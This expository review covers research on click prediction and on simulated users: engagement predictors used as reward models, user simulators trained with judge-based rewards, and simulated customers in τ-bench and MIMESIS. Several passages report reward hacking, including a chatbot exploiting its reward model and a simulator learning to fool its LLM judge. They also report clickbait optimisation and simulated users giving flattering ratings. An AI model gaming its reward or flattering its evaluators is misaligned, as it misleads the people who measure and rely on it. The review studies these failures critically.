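| Likes per view on short videos | Title, category and description of four frames | 58.0 | 78.0 | 50 |
| Clicks on news articles | Headlines and the reader's last ten clicks | 38.6 | 38.1 | About 22 |
| Watching a short video for a long time | Captions only | 53.5 | 55.9 | 50 |

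The 20-point advantage on likes comes from 200 new videos that Jung and An set aside for a pre-registered test, and it depends on the frame descriptions. With only titles and categories, the advantage was 9 points and no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. Video length was also a strong clue. In an earlier sample of 942 videos, a rule based on length alone was right 68.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the model trained on titles and categories. Among new videos of similar length, the trained model with frame descriptions still led by about 15 points.

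For news, knowing what a person had clicked before helped more than training did. It added about nine points for both Sonnet and the trained model. A click history records what that reader actually chose, so Sonnet, which was only prompted, no longer relied solely on general ideas about what people like.

No method based only on captions predicted watch time well. Sonnet improved to 59.4% when it also received the viewer's history, while the trained model's score hardly changed. Jung and An suggest that their training may have failed to teach the model to use that history. Captions also contain little information about a video's quality, so they may lack much of what is needed to predict watch time.

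The records of likes and news clicks have another problem, because a recommendation system decided who saw each item. Suppose a football video and a cooking video would each get likes from 10% of the subject's fans and 1% of everyone else. The system shows the football video to 900 fans and 100 other people, and the cooking video to 100 fans and 900 others. The football video gets about 91 likes and the cooking video about 19. A model trained on these totals would learn that football videos are more likeable, when the difference came from who was shown each video.

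Testing on other videos from the same platform would not expose this mistake, because the same system also influenced their likes. The 20-point gain may partly reflect what the platform promoted. The watch-time pairs are less affected by this problem because the platform inserted those videos into people's feeds at random, but the training data still came from its ordinary recommendations.

A model trained on even a large log may not be able to predict what will happen if a company changes something. Persson and colleagues point out that training only on the existing version of a product does little to make a model learn the effect of a different version. Upworthy's records are unusually useful because they include the results of thousands of deliberate changes in wording.

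### Predicting clicks and trying to get more of them

Chai's characters were trained to increase engagement, whereas Jung and An's model scores well when it predicts engagement correctly, whether the click rate is high or low. For example, it does well if it predicts that few people will click on a dull headline and few do. A model trained to write headlines that get clicks would be penalised for writing that headline, even if it were the most accurate one for the article.

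A click predictor becomes a reward model when a developer uses its scores to train a headline writer. The predictor's own training need not change.

This can make a good predictor less reliable. If a hundred headlines all have a true click rate of 1.5%, and a predictor's errors are typically about 0.3 points in either direction, its predictions will be right on average, but the highest prediction will be around 2.25%. Anyone who chooses that headline will expect a click rate 50% higher than the true one. Training a writer to score well on the predictor can make the problem worse, as Meta found with version 12 of its chatbot characters.

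Advertising companies have combined prediction and writing in this way for years. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) traces the use of click predictors as rewards for writing advertisements back to 2019. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) defines its objective as the expected gain in click rate over a human-written advertisement.

The most detailed public test comes from Meta, which offers advertisers a tool that suggests variations on their text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) collected past advertisements that differed only in their wording and trained a reward model to give higher scores to the versions with higher click rates. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small, now old Llama model to write text that scored highly. They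 had to add a length penalty because the Llama model otherwise wrote text that was too long.

The Upworthy results suggest how such a habit can develop. Longer headlines won somewhat more often, so a model predicting the winner of two headlines that editors have already written can reasonably favor the longer one. A model that writes its own text can exploit the same pattern by adding words.

Jiang and colleagues tested their model for ten weeks with nearly 35,000 US advertisers. Those randomly assigned to it had a 6.7% higher click rate (roughly 3.3% versus 3.1%) and created 18.5% more variations than those given a model trained to imitate selected advertisements. A difference in click rate at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming.

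The result shows that training a language model with a click predictor can increase real clicks, at least when the training includes penalties and a human advertiser must approve each text. It does not show whether customers benefited. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they use clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady training signal. Their main results cover clicks, views and the number of advertisements, but not whether the text became more misleading.

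Misleading headlines show most clearly why predicting clicks and writing headlines need different safeguards. Suppose an editor invents the headline "Batman's creator finally admits the truth about his illness". If it would attract many clicks, a high score from the predictor is accurate and deceives nobody. But a model trained to write headlines that earn high scores would learn to produce similar fabrications, and a more accurate predictor would not prevent this.

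The safeguard has to come from another objective. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses one model to push headlines towards features that attract readers and another to push them away from clickbait, with an adjustable weight on each. *Interactor* (2026), a system that writes descriptions for search advertisements, combines predicted clicks with separate checks on quality. Both still require someone to decide how many clicks to give up for more accurate or less sensational text.

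Jung and An warn that their model could be used to optimise clickbait, and they did not test it as a reward. But an editor who uses it to pick the best of four drafts is already optimising for clicks, though only weakly, because every option is a headline that a person was willing to write.

Upworthy's editors did much the same without a language model, and other publishers copied their style. In 2015, Upworthy co-founder Peter Koechley said "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", and in 2016 Facebook announced changes that made headlines in that style less visible. Predictions based on Upworthy's old click data may therefore be less accurate today, partly because so many publishers used the same style to get clicks.

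## Chat users trained on three different rewards

A chat log contains only one reply to each message, whereas thousands of visitors saw each Upworthy headline and thousands of people answered each Pew question. Anyone who trains a simulated user on chat logs therefore has to decide how to score a plausible reply that differs from the real one.

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to simulate chat users, using three different rewards separately. The first was for writing a reply that resembled the real one, the second for making the real reply more probable, and the third for convincing an LLM judge that the model's reply was the human one.

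The conversations came from Reddit discussions and from PRISM, a collection of chats between language models and participants from 75 countries. For each person, Wang and colleagues set aside a few earlier chats or threads as a history. Another model condensed this history into a short persona that described traits such as the person's verbal habits and usual message length. The simulated user received the history, the persona and the current conversation, and wrote the person's next message. The tests used 128 PRISM participants and 102 Reddit users who were not in the training data.

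All three versions began with supervised fine-tuning on real replies, each preceded by notes on why the person might have written it. Qwen3-8B had written these notes after seeing the reply, and each version learned to write its own notes and then the reply. During reinforcement learning, each version then wrote four replies to each message, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

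### One exchange under three rewards

Suppose Tom, who usually types short questions in lower case, asks a chatbot how long to boil eggs. The chatbot tells him and offers tips on peeling them. Tom's real reply is "why do some of them float". The table shows three attempts to simulate this reply, with invented scores.

| The model's notes | The reply it writes | Similarity | Log-probability of Tom's reply | Judge's score | Judge-based reward |
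|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He accepts the offer | "Yes, please share your tips for peeling them." | 0 | −3.5 | 2 | 0.17 |
| He asks about something odd he has noticed | "is it bad if an egg floats" | 0.6 | −2.3 | 4 | 0.50 |
| He asks a short question about peeling | "whats the trick to peeling them" | 0 | −3.2 | 5 | 0.67 |

For the similarity reward, an LLM judge picks out one to three key points in the real reply, scores how well the simulated reply covers them, and subtracts a penalty for irrelevant or unsupported additions. Tom's message is about floating eggs, so the two replies about peeling get no reward, however natural they sound.

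The probability reward ignores the reply that the model writes. It depends on how well the model's notes prepare it to predict the real one:

r = (1/|y*|) log p(y* | x, u, z),

where y* is Tom's real reply, |y*| is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, u is the information about Tom and z is the model's notes. A value of −2.3 means that the model gave each token of Tom's reply a probability of about 10% on average (a geometric mean), while −3.2 corresponds to about 4%. Notes about something odd make "float" easier to predict than notes about peeling do.

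Wang and colleagues took this reward from Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, who had combined it with continued supervised training. Wang and colleagues dropped the supervised part because their training was more stable without it. Used alone, the reward did worse than the other two, but that doesn't settle how well the original combination works.

For the judge-based reward, a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, is given Tom's history and the real and simulated replies in random order. Its verdict becomes a score s from 1 (the real reply is definitely the human one) to 7 (the simulated reply definitely is). The short question about peeling sounds like Tom and follows from the chatbot's offer, so the judge could easily pick it over what Tom actually wrote.

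### The cap on the judge's score

The score becomes a reward through the formula

r = (min(s, 5) − 1)/6.

A tie at s = 4 gets a reward of 0.5, and any score of 5 or more gets 0.67. In preliminary runs, Wang and colleagues found that the model learned to look more human to the judge than real people do, though they give no figures. Outscoring real people suggests that the model has learned to produce something the judge overrates, as Meta's version 12 did with its reward model. The cap removes the incentive to raise a score from 5 to 7, but narrowly beating the real person still gets a higher reward than matching them.

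The cap may also discourage variety. A perfect imitation of Tom, odd remarks included, might get a 2 from the judge half the time and a 6 the other half. Its average score would be 4, but its average reward would be only 0.42, because the cap reduces the reward for a 6 but not for a 2. A simulated user that always asks a safe, typical question and always ties would earn 0.5. Wang and colleagues generated only one reply per situation in their tests, so we can't tell from their results whether training reduced variety.

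The judge follows a scoring guide. It gives each reply up to one point for responding to a sensible part of the conversation, one for pursuing a goal the person might have, and one for matching the person's style and length. It then subtracts points for faults such as copying old messages or sounding like an assistant. The difference between the two totals determines s.

One example in the paper shows how unreliable the judge's reasoning can be. A user asked where rain comes from, and the chatbot offered to explain the water cycle. The user's real reply was "is it safe to drink the rain", and the simulated one was "What is the water cycle?" The judge correctly chose the real reply, scoring it 2.8 against 2.0, because this user "consistently types in lowercase" and often omits question marks. But five of the user's seven earlier messages begin with a capital letter, and six end with a question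 mark.

The simulated reply scored 0.3 for style. Full marks would have raised its total to 2.7, close enough for a tie, and its reward from 0.33 to 0.50. One example can't show how often the judge makes such mistakes, but training on many such mistakes would teach the model the judge's idea of casual typing rather than the user's habits.

### Attempts to stop the model exploiting the judge

Wang and colleagues also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real one, and gave the judge an automatic check for phrases of five words copied from the history or the conversation. Some of the judge's instructions are unusually specific, warning against stacked sarcastic questions, phrases such as "that's not X, that's Y", and unnatural abbreviations such as "'em". Wang and colleagues don't explain where these warnings came from, but they look like responses to tricks that earlier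 versions of the model had learned.

Wang and colleagues evaluated the models with a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to catch tricks that worked only on the training judge. Sonnet rated the judge-trained model as the most human on both chat and Reddit. Larger assistants without this training, including GPT-5, did little better than the untrained 8B model because their replies tended to be long and heavily hedged. However, Sonnet used the same scoring guide as the training judge, so a model that had learned to exploit a weakness in the guide could have received undeservedly high scores from both.

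Kang, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman provide other evidence that a judge's approval can diverge from accurate prediction. They found that training on a judge's ratings made a model assign lower probability to real human replies. Wang and colleagues, however, report that their judge-trained model's replies were about as similar to the real ones as the similarity-trained model's, though the similarity was low for both. In a comparison of different inputs, one judge-trained version scored 4.7% for similarity on chat.

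In that comparison, the model's human-likeness scores hardly changed when it received only the short persona, without the person's earlier messages, though its replies were less similar to the real ones. A few notes on style were enough for the judge to rate the replies as human-like, but predicting what the person would bring up next required more information about them.

### The test with 360 people

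Wang and colleagues then recruited 360 people. Each person read the histories of ten users and decided which of two replies each user had written. This produced 600 decisions for each model on each dataset. The table shows how often people chose the simulated reply over the real one, with 95% margins of error. Wang and colleagues left out the probability-trained model because it had done worse with the LLM judge.

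| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | .49 ± .06 | .41 ± .05 |
| Similarity reward | .50 ± .06 | .52 ± .05 |
| Judge-based reward | .57 ± .05 | .50 ± .05 |

On Reddit, both rewards improved on supervised training, but the difference between them could easily be chance, so people there did not share Sonnet's preference for the judge-trained model over the similarity-trained one. On chat, people chose the judge-trained model's replies more often than either alternative's, with p-values of 0.044 and 0.022. Those results are fairly weak because Wang and colleagues made four such comparisons. After Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, only the improvement over supervised training on Reddit would remain significant at the 5% level.

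Wang and colleagues suggest that people may be worse judges than Sonnet, which identified the real reply at least as accurately in most conditions. Reddit was particularly hard for the participants, who had to read nearly 1,700 words per decision on average. But Sonnet's accuracy doesn't remove the concern about its scoring guide, and only the human results don't depend on that guide.

### Why 57% is not better than 50%

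If Tom had written both replies himself, on two different days, nobody could tell which one came from the log, so over many pairs the logged one would win half the time. A perfect simulation of Tom would also win half the time, whoever the raters were. A rate of 57% means that people could partly tell the real replies from the simulated ones, but more often took the simulated ones for real.

Fidelity therefore depends on how close the rate is to 50%, not on how high it is. By that standard, the supervised and similarity-trained models already did as well on chat as this test can measure, and training with the judge-based reward moved the model away from 50%. Wang and colleagues present the 57% as its best result, which is reasonable if the aim is to be convincing but not if it is to reproduce what users do.

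The judge-trained model may have won because it was more predictable than the people it imitated. In the paper's chat example, the real user changed the subject, as people often do, while every model stayed on topic. A rater who expects each message to follow from the last would wrongly take the change of subject as a sign of a machine. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could check whether raters were fooled more often when the real reply changed the subject.

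A rate of exactly 50% would not guarantee fidelity either, since raters would also produce it by guessing. Pure guessing is less likely because the raters had to pass questions about what they had read. But they didn't know the users, so while they could judge whether a reply sounded like a particular user, they couldn't judge whether that user would have wanted to send it.

Wang and colleagues also tested the chat-trained models on conversations in which people book services. In one, the real customer heard that a ride was available and asked when it would arrive, while the judge-trained model asked for the pickup address. That question sounds natural, but a customer would normally know where they want to be picked up.

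### HumanLM's underlying states and UserLM's next words

*HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also rewards resemblance to the real reply, but adds a reward for identifying the user's state behind that reply. The model describes this state along six dimensions: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication style. For Tom, it might write that his goal is to find out whether the eggs are safe and that his emotion is mild puzzlement. An LLM judge scores how consistent each description is with the real reply.

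The separate scores are meant to show which part of a reply was wrong. A simulated commenter with the right opinion but the wrong tone might get the same overall resemblance score as one with the right tone but the wrong opinion, so that score would give little indication of what to change in training. HumanLM trains on one dimension at a time, and before writing a full reply, it writes notes on the user's likely states.

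The judge infers what users believed and felt from the text of their messages, and nobody asked the users themselves. The reward therefore measures agreement with one model's reading of a message, so an angry person who writes politely would probably count as calm.

Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on news comments, book reviews, personal advice on Reddit, political blogs, chats with assistants and business emails. A judge scored how well each reply captured the main points of the real one, on a scale where 100 would be a complete match:

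| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average over the six datasets |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on real replies | 6.5 |
| None | 9.5 |
| Reward for resemblance, with notes | 10.4 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 |

Supervised training made the replies worse by this measure than no training. Those replies imitated people's tone well but were often too long and took the opposite side of the argument. HumanLM was clearly better, but its replies still captured only a small part of what people wrote. Its lead also varied by dataset. On chats with assistants, it scored 6.08, against 5.83 for the best alternative, which used the reward for resemblance without notes.

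That comparison included UserLM, which Naous and colleagues fine-tuned from an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had no assistant training. They used no judge or reward, and trained it only to predict the next word of what users typed in ChatGPT conversations. UserLM had earlier succeeded at staying in the user's role, but it scored only 2.47 in the test by Wu and colleagues.

The low score has several possible causes. UserLM was built from a different model from the others, and the test was run by Wu and colleagues, who developed its competitor. The measure also penalises a model that reproduces the full range of users, because a model scores higher by always giving the most common reply, as with exact matches on survey answers. UserLM therefore rarely predicted the particular message a user sent, but its messages may still have resembled those of users in general.

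The strongest evidence for HumanLM comes from 111 people who wrote their own reply to a Reddit post and then rated three simulated versions of it. Of these participants, 41.4% rated HumanLM's reply the most similar to their own, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model's and 27.9% for that of the model trained only on resemblance. Unlike the strangers in the test by Wang and colleagues, the participants could recognise the views being simulated because those views were their own.

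The paper gives the share of participants who found HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own as 55.9% in one place and 68.6% in another. A more important limitation is that nobody rated a reply from another real person. If most people give much the same advice about a post, a stranger's reply might also seem very similar, and HumanLM's score would be little evidence that it understands the individual.

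Of the participants, 76.6% rated HumanLM's reply as quite natural or better, compared with 72.1% for the untrained model, a difference of about five people. The similarity reward that Wang and colleagues tested leaves out the six dimensions, so no one has compared HumanLM directly with the judge-based reward.

### Whether to start from a base model

UserLM starts from a base model, one trained only to predict text, while HumanLM and Wang and colleagues' models start from an assistant. Kang argues that base models are the right choice because assistant training narrows the range of voices a model produces. According to Kang, an assistant told to play a user produces an assistant's version of how a user should behave, and many failures blamed on language models in general come from using assistants to simulate users.

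Kang compared seven open models before and after assistant training, on Reddit threads, chats with assistants and conversations about shared tasks. One measure was perplexity, which expresses how hard a text is to predict as a number of equally likely options for each token. The figures below, for Reddit, are converted from Kang's results:

| Model | Perplexity of its own text | Perplexity of human text |
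|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-14B, assistant | 3 | 86 |
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 17 | 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B, assistant | 10 | 13 |

Both base models predicted people's messages better than the assistants made from them did. The difference was very large for Qwen, whose assistant predicted its own writing very well but human writing very poorly, and modest for Mistral. Kang also proposes that a faithful model should predict its own text and human text about equally well, and by that test the Mistral assistant did better than its base version. The damage from training evidently depends a lot on how the developer carries it out.

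In one travel-planning conversation, the planner opened by asking how the user was. The real user said they were fine, but an assistant model playing the user immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across models, assistants expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with about 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. The model that counted the preferences may have exaggerated the gap, because assistants tended to repeat the wording of their instructions while base models paraphrased it.

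Kang's results also give some evidence against always preferring base models. In conversations about booking hotels, restaurants and the like, Kang compared how often simulated users and people made each kind of move, such as giving information or making a request. On a scale from 0 (identical to people) to 1, the assistant version of Qwen2.5-14B had a divergence of 0.119 and the base version 0.175. For sequences of three moves, the two versions were almost equal.

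Kang's tandem model, in which a base model writes several candidate messages and an assistant selects one without editing it, did better than any single model in that test. Its divergence was 0.088 for single moves. For sequences of three it was 0.280, compared with 0.321 for the best single model. Chai's app also used one model to write messages and another to select them, but it selected for engagement, while Kang's tandem model selects for fit with the conversation. The tandem model kept nearly all the variety of the base model, which suggests that assistant training does little harm when the assistant is used only to select messages.

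The comparison is also somewhat unfair to assistants. Kang told them little more than to simulate a user and continue the conversation, so the results apply to the simplest kind of role-play prompt. Lin and colleagues note that base models have a weakness too, because small changes in a prompt's wording can change their output.

Wang and colleagues' results support Kang's criticism of prompting, but not necessarily the remedy. GPT-5 simulated users poorly despite being much more capable, as Kang would expect. But an 8B assistant trained on a few thousand real messages was chosen about as often as real people on chat, so its earlier assistant training did not prevent a convincing imitation. Suh and colleagues similarly found in survey experiments that tuning removed most of an assistant's disadvantage. Wang and colleagues did not repeat their training with a base model. A direct test would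 train the base and assistant versions of one model on each of the three rewards, then generate many replies to every message to compare variety as well as win rates.

### Invented personal details

Suppose the simulated Tom writes, "my daughter won't eat runny yolks", but nothing in the real Tom's history mentions a daughter. The simulation has made up a detail about a real person, which would be harmless if Tom were an invented customer. Penalising every new detail would make simulated users unrealistically guarded, because real people constantly mention things they have never mentioned before.

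The three rewards treat the daughter differently. The similarity reward subtracts up to a full point for unsupported additions, and it drops to zero if the model presents another speaker's experience as Tom's. The probability reward has no such penalty because it doesn't score the written reply. The judge-based reward penalises unsupported claims about the other speaker, such as a motive or conflict that nobody mentioned, but its scoring guide has no specific penalty for a plausible invention about Tom himself. The reward could even encourage a small domestic detail if it makes the message sound more human.

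Even the inventions that the guide does cover carry fairly small penalties. The most severe penalty of one kind takes 0.75 points off a reply's total. If two replies are otherwise equal, it lowers the judge's score from 4 to 3 and the reward from 0.50 to 0.33.

Wang and colleagues took more care with the persona. The model that wrote it had to rely on the user's own messages, avoid inferring demographic traits and put "unknown" where the evidence was weak. They also separately scored how specific each reply was to the user and the conversation, capping replies that invented personal facts at 0.40 out of 1. On chat, however, the judge-trained model's replies scored higher than the real ones. The score combines several qualities, so it doesn't measure how often any model invented something. Wu and colleagues don't report how often this happened either, although HumanLM's objective counts any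 state that is missing from the real reply as an error.

Kang invents the details in advance. A base model writes a long first-person life story, and an assistant rejects versions that contradict themselves. The story then precedes every question, so the simulated person gives the same answer about children each time, although the answer is still invented.

Consistency matters most when researchers use simulated users to compare two versions of a product. To measure how far invented traits shift between versions, Lin and colleagues calculate the total variation distance between the two user groups' answers about a trait the product could not have changed. If 30% of one chatbot's users and 50% of the other's say they have children, the distance is 0.20. Small samples produce some distance by chance, so researchers need a baseline for comparison. A distance of zero would show only that the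 model invented children equally often in both groups.

To reduce the shift, Lin and colleagues collected the traits that simulated users claimed after talking to either version, chose one answer at random for each user, and wrote it into that user's persona before running the experiment again. This substantially reduced the bias when the traits were relevant to the product and the outcome, as exercise habits were in a test of health coaches. Less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes increased the bias.

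## Simulated customers used to test and train assistants

To simulate a customer, developers give a language model a goal, such as exchanging a desk lamp, and have it talk to an assistant that can look up and change orders. They use the outcome to score or train the assistant. A simulated customer that volunteers every detail and never loses patience is easier to serve than real shoppers are, so the assistant can appear to work better than it will with them.

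A common test of this kind, τ-bench, consists of airline and retail tasks. In one, the simulated customer is instructed to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Only the customer sees this instruction, while the assistant has the airline's policies and software tools for searching and booking. After the conversation, a program gives the assistant a 1 if the booking database is in the expected state and a 0 if it isn't.

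### People in the simulated customer's place

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 US adults to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, for 495 conversations in total. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers. The assistant was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so only the customer changed. The human participants were also acting from written instructions, and may have been more patient than someone who had really missed a flight.

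The researchers compared four dimensions of behaviour. Communication style includes politeness and message length, and information pattern is how much customers disclose and how early. Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt, and error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan. A program counted these behaviours using word lists and text patterns, so it could count a change of plan as an error reaction even when the assistant had made no error.

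GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. 1.0% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. It expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did (14.6% against 7.3%). In one task, a customer was returning an air purifier, and the assistant asked for a name and ZIP code. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o gave the same details in a full sentence and explained that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns and the person in eight.

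For each measure, Zhou and colleagues calculated a similarity score,

100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of the two values).

GPT-4o scores about 48 for polite turns and 7 for short ones. Each dimension's score is the average of its measures. The scores compare overall rates, so they would not reveal a simulator that made every customer equally polite when real customers range from curt to effusive.

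In *MIMESIS*, which introduces a new simulator, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) later calculated the same scores for newer models. The last three rows of the table show their results.

| Customer | Communication style | Information pattern | Clarification | Error reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 |
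| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 89.8 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8 | 85.7 | 67.9 | 71.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1 | 88.5 | 70.4 | 60.5 |

The newer models are closer to people in style than GPT-4o was, but still far from matching them. Progress is also uneven, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much older and weaker model. GPT-5-mini was still too polite. On a set of 50 tasks, it was polite in 44% of its turns, compared with 11% for people.

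### A test that is too easy

The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. With most of the general-purpose models it did better, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Whether that matters to a developer depends on whether all assistants benefit equally. An invented example shows what can go wrong if they don't. Suppose that 90% of simulated customers but only 45% of real ones give their details without being asked:

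| | Success with forthcoming customers | Success with reticent customers | Simulated test | Real customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80% | 50% | 77% | 63.5% |
| Assistant B | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |

A developer who relied on the simulation would choose A, although B would serve more real customers successfully. Zhou and colleagues can't say how often this happens, because their human participants talked to only one assistant. They also didn't vary cooperation on its own, so the link between cooperative customers and the higher success rate is plausible but unproven.

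A low success rate doesn't show that a simulated customer is realistic either. The assistant's success rate was below the human baseline with all four models that researchers had trained to behave like users or characters, including UserLM and a version of HumanLM. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. UserLM sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent. A simulated customer that loses track of its goal makes the assistant fail for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its service.

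Asking the simulator to be less helpful had mixed results. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Its polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, still well above the 11% for people on those tasks. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the assistant's success rates moved further from those it had with people. The trial covered only one prompt and 50 tasks, so a better prompt might still work.

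Phan and colleagues report a larger gap for newer models. With three of these models as simulated customers, a GPT-5.5 assistant succeeded in 82.4 to 84.4% of conversations, compared with 63.6% with people. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with people for a GPT-5.2 assistant, and the human scores in the two papers' behaviour tables also match. If Phan and colleagues reused the earlier human result, part of the gap of about 20 points may come from a better assistant rather than easier customers.

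### Customers who are too easily satisfied

Simulated users can also fill in satisfaction surveys, but their answers can make an assistant look better than real customers find it. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations as the human participants. On a question with three options about whether the assistant seemed human-like ("no", "partially" or "yes"), its average answer was 1.11 options higher than theirs. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the assistant again, and its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale.

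This looks like flattery, although GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the assistant had completed the task.

Participants thought the assistant had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check is too narrow, and other researchers have found errors in τ-bench's tasks and scoring. However, the participants could not compare the result with the expected final state of the database. Some may have been satisfied with a wrong booking, much as the simulated users in the earlier experiment on manipulation rewarded false confirmations.

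### Assistants trained with different simulated users

Measuring how closely a simulator resembles people can't show which differences matter. Overusing dashes may be harmless, but a simulator that answers every question may leave an assistant unprepared for users who don't reply. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges simulators by the assistants they help to train.

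The researchers trained several copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with a different simulated user. In the main comparison, all the simulated users came from the same larger model. Three were prompted: one received basic instructions, one started with a real user's first message, and one was given a persona, such as an impatient person. They fine-tuned the fourth on the users' messages in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT models.

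Each simulated user had a goal, which the assistant had to infer from the messages. After up to five exchanges, two LLM judges that were given the goal scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and their average score was the reward for reinforcement learning. The simulated user did not give the reward, so it influenced the assistant only through the conversation.

The researchers then had 283 people work on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. At each turn, a participant saw replies from two unnamed assistants, picked the better one and continued from it. Each conversation lasted at least five turns.

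| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic prompted user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against trained with the basic prompted user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1 |

Here a higher percentage is better, unlike in the test where people tried to tell simulated chat messages from real ones. Training with the prompted simulated user did not detectably benefit people, but training with the one built from human data benefited them moderately. Participants often described the second assistant as more personal and attentive to context, though some found its replies too long when they wanted something brief.

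People did not test the assistants trained with the two more elaborate prompted users. For those, Suh and colleagues relied on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, each with a checklist that LLM judges apply to the reply:

| Simulated user during training | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Basic prompt | 53.6% |
| Real first message | 56.6% |
| Persona | 57.7% |
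| Fine-tuned on human turns | 61.5% |

More realistic prompting closed much of the gap. WildBench also draws on WildChat, so it may favour a simulator trained on messages from the same population, although its conversations were held out of WildChat's public release. The human study doesn't have that problem, but it covered only writing. On WildBench, the fine-tuned user's advantage over the basic prompted one was largest in creative writing and was not detectable in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on finding the right answer than on understanding the person.

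A larger simulator helped only when it had learned from people. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's checklist score from 60.7% to 64.8%. Replacing the model behind the persona-based simulator with a newer 32-billion-parameter model raised the score from 57.7% to 59.2%, but the assistants' head-to-head results were too close to show a real improvement.

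Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant per simulator, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs. Still, the human result is the best evidence so far that training a simulated user on human messages makes it more useful. Such a simulator may not be useful everywhere, since UserLM was also trained on WildChat but was one of the least faithful customers in the τ-bench comparison.

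### MIMESIS and difficult customers

MIMESIS, from researchers at Meta and two universities, was trained on human messages and also trained to be difficult. Its larger version has nine billion parameters. Like UserLM, it first learned to predict the next human message, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections.

Phan and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 2,155 conversations whose users had reported why they sent their messages and what they thought of the assistant's replies. The model learned to write a private thought before each message, and the assistant sees only the message. HumanLM's training had instead relied on a judge to infer what users felt. People can misjudge their own reasons, but their reports can include information missing from their messages.

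The third stage used reinforcement learning on 23 simulation tasks and a set of customer-support scenarios. GPT-5.6 had gone through the users' messages and reported thoughts to identify 13 awkward behaviours, such as adding requirements late, refusing to answer a clarifying question, or judging a reply by a standard the user never mentioned. Two thirds of the support scenarios assigned one of these behaviours to the customer, and the rest assigned none. The reward was

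r = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5,

where e measures whether the behaviour appears, p whether it comes at a suitable point, n whether the conversation is natural and c whether the customer keeps to the facts of the case. If the model announced the behaviour ("as a frustrated customer, I will now…") instead of acting it out, the reward was halved.

The weights penalise fabrication only lightly. A customer who adds requirements at the right moment, in perfectly natural language, but gets the facts of the case entirely wrong would still earn (2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0) / 5 = 0.90. One who keeps to the facts and sounds natural but never shows the behaviour would earn only 0.30. However, the average consistency score hardly changed during training, so the model does not seem to have exploited this weakness.

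The behaviour training raised MIMESIS's score for overall resemblance to people on τ-bench from 73.9 to 80.2. The score averages the four behaviour scores and a measure based on the assistant's success. For that measure, the researchers group tasks by difficulty, compare the assistant's success rates with real and simulated customers in each group, and average the gaps. The average gap was 6.9 percentage points for MIMESIS and 18.8 for GPT-5.5. But if the human figures do come from conversations with an older assistant, this comparison makes MIMESIS look more realistic than it is. A better assistant should succeed more often with real people, so a simulated customer with whom it only matches the old success rate may be too difficult.

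One retail task shows how MIMESIS can overdo a trait. The instructions describe the customer as a private person who is reluctant to share information. The human participant asked why the assistant needed a name and ZIP code, then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave the details immediately. The nine-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS kept refusing and asked for a transfer, while the smaller version hesitated and then cooperated, as the person had.

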